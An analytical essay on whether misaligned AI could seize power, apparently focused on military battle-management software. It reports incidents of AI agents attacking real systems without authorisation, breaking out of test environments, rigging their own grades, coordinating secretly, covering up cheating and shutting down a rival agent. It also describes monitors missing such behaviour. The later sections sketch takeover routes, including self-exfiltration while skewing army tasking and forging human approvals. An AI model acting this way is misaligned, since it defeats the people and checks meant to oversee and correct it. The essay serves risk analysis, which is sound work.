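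An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised it was on the real internet, but it kept going in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

None of this amounts to an attempt to seize power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents. Of the four outcomes, the one these incidents resemble is a single misdirected action, and each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

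OpenAI's models went further during a test in July 2026. By Christiano's account, reported in 24 Chasa, they broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face to look for information about how OpenAI would grade them. Within a week they had effectively taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and given themselves high scores. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, the agents also communicated secretly through message boards and covered up their cheating. This is evidence of secrecy and coordination, two of the four things a larger attempt would need.

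The agents wanted a good grade. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, the incident lacked two main features of a takeover attempt: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

Copies of a model do not always cooperate. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. If models in different headquarters had similar incentives to compete, they might expose each other's mistakes.

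Sceptics point out that these were tests with the usual protections removed. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares them to crash tests of cars without seatbelts or airbags. Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the models acted of their own volition, because training had rewarded undetected cheating and OpenAI had given them impossible tasks. It also says there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

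Anthropic's results partly support the sceptics. Its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, and safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But an accidental internet connection can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Skewed advice would also have the same effect on a headquarters whether the model had learned to cheat in training or had a will of its own.

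Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. This was not a military test, but a tired officer who reads a similar explanation may do no better than a monitor built to look for sabotage.

The other possibility is that the models misjudged whether their situation was real. Armies use the same software for war and for exercises with invented enemies. A model that mistook a real operation for an exercise might recommend actions it would otherwise have avoided. This would be dangerous, but it would not be a takeover attempt, and it could happen even if the model had no hidden goals.

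On the wider question of risk from misaligned models, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that "low" was the best guess for July's models, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

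The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review's reasoning matters more here than its rating, because if limited capability is the main protection, that protection weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, again judged catastrophic risk from July's models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

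Neither METR nor Anthropic tested a model inside Maven or NGC2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside Anthropic. That may be right, since Anthropic's own staff use its strongest models most heavily, but a military headquarters is an unusual customer. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic warned in February that models that governments use heavily might manipulate decisions. It is also unclear which of Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitors, if any, run on classified military networks.

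The evidence shows that current models sometimes take harmful actions nobody authorised and that some of them hide it, but not that any model has a goal of commanding forces. Steering an army for weeks, unlike cheating on a test, would require a goal that lasts much longer than one task, and nobody has found such a goal in these incidents.

### Routes that need no military network

Christiano's second lecture describes four areas in which AI might have an advantage over people: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. None of them requires an AI to be part of an army's command software. An AI could hack a power grid from outside, or win political influence through people who thought it was on their side.

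The route through an AI company looks easier than the military route on all four requirements. The AI already has access, because it writes much of the company's code and helps train its successors. It has to keep its plan secret from a few thousand employees at most, rather than from an army. Its copies run on the same computers, which makes coordination simple. It needs hardly anyone to obey it until it acts outside the company.

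Other routes to a takeover are harder in some ways. A biological weapon would need a laboratory and people or robots to work in it, but it wouldn't need soldiers to obey orders. Persuasion would need many people to cooperate, but the AI could look for them over years and ignore anyone who refused. Army officers would be riskier to rely on, because they are trained to check orders and could use their weapons if they decided that something was wrong.

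All of these routes probably need AI that is more capable than today's, and researchers disagree about when such AI will arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert will emerge from rapid self-improvement before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The smaller military outcomes do not require more capable AI. A model no better than current ones could misdirect a patrol and might be able to skew a supply plan for a few weeks.

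An AI capable enough to command an army against its government would probably have easier ways to gain power, so battle management software is unlikely to be its only route, or even its main one. The software would be more useful to the AI for weakening the government's response. A government that had lost control of an AI might have to send troops to a data centre, cut the building's power or shoot down drones around it, and it would plan all this with the same software it used for other military operations.

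Suppose a misaligned model in a company's data centre needs two days to copy itself to computers abroad. Another copy, inside the army's planning software, rates the reports about the data centre as unreliable, ranks a false threat at a port above them, and assigns the nearest battalion's lorries to another unit. Nobody fires on the government or disobeys an order. The battalion arrives a day late, which sometimes happens without any interference, and by then the model is running in several countries. In this case influence over tasking would gain the model a day, but it would need other capabilities to complete a takeover.

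Such a delay could be decisive, so influence over tasking may be important even as one contribution among several to a takeover. Causing a delay would also be easier than gaining lasting command, since it needs a few plausible decisions and secrecy for about one news cycle. The government's best protection would be a way to get that battalion its orders and lorries without the shared software.

If a force consisted mostly of armed machines, and a single network assigned their tasks and supplied their fuel and weapons, an AI in that network would need very few people to obey it. Even if humans kept engagement authority over every weapon, the AI might need only to forge their approval if the machines relied on the same network to authenticate it.
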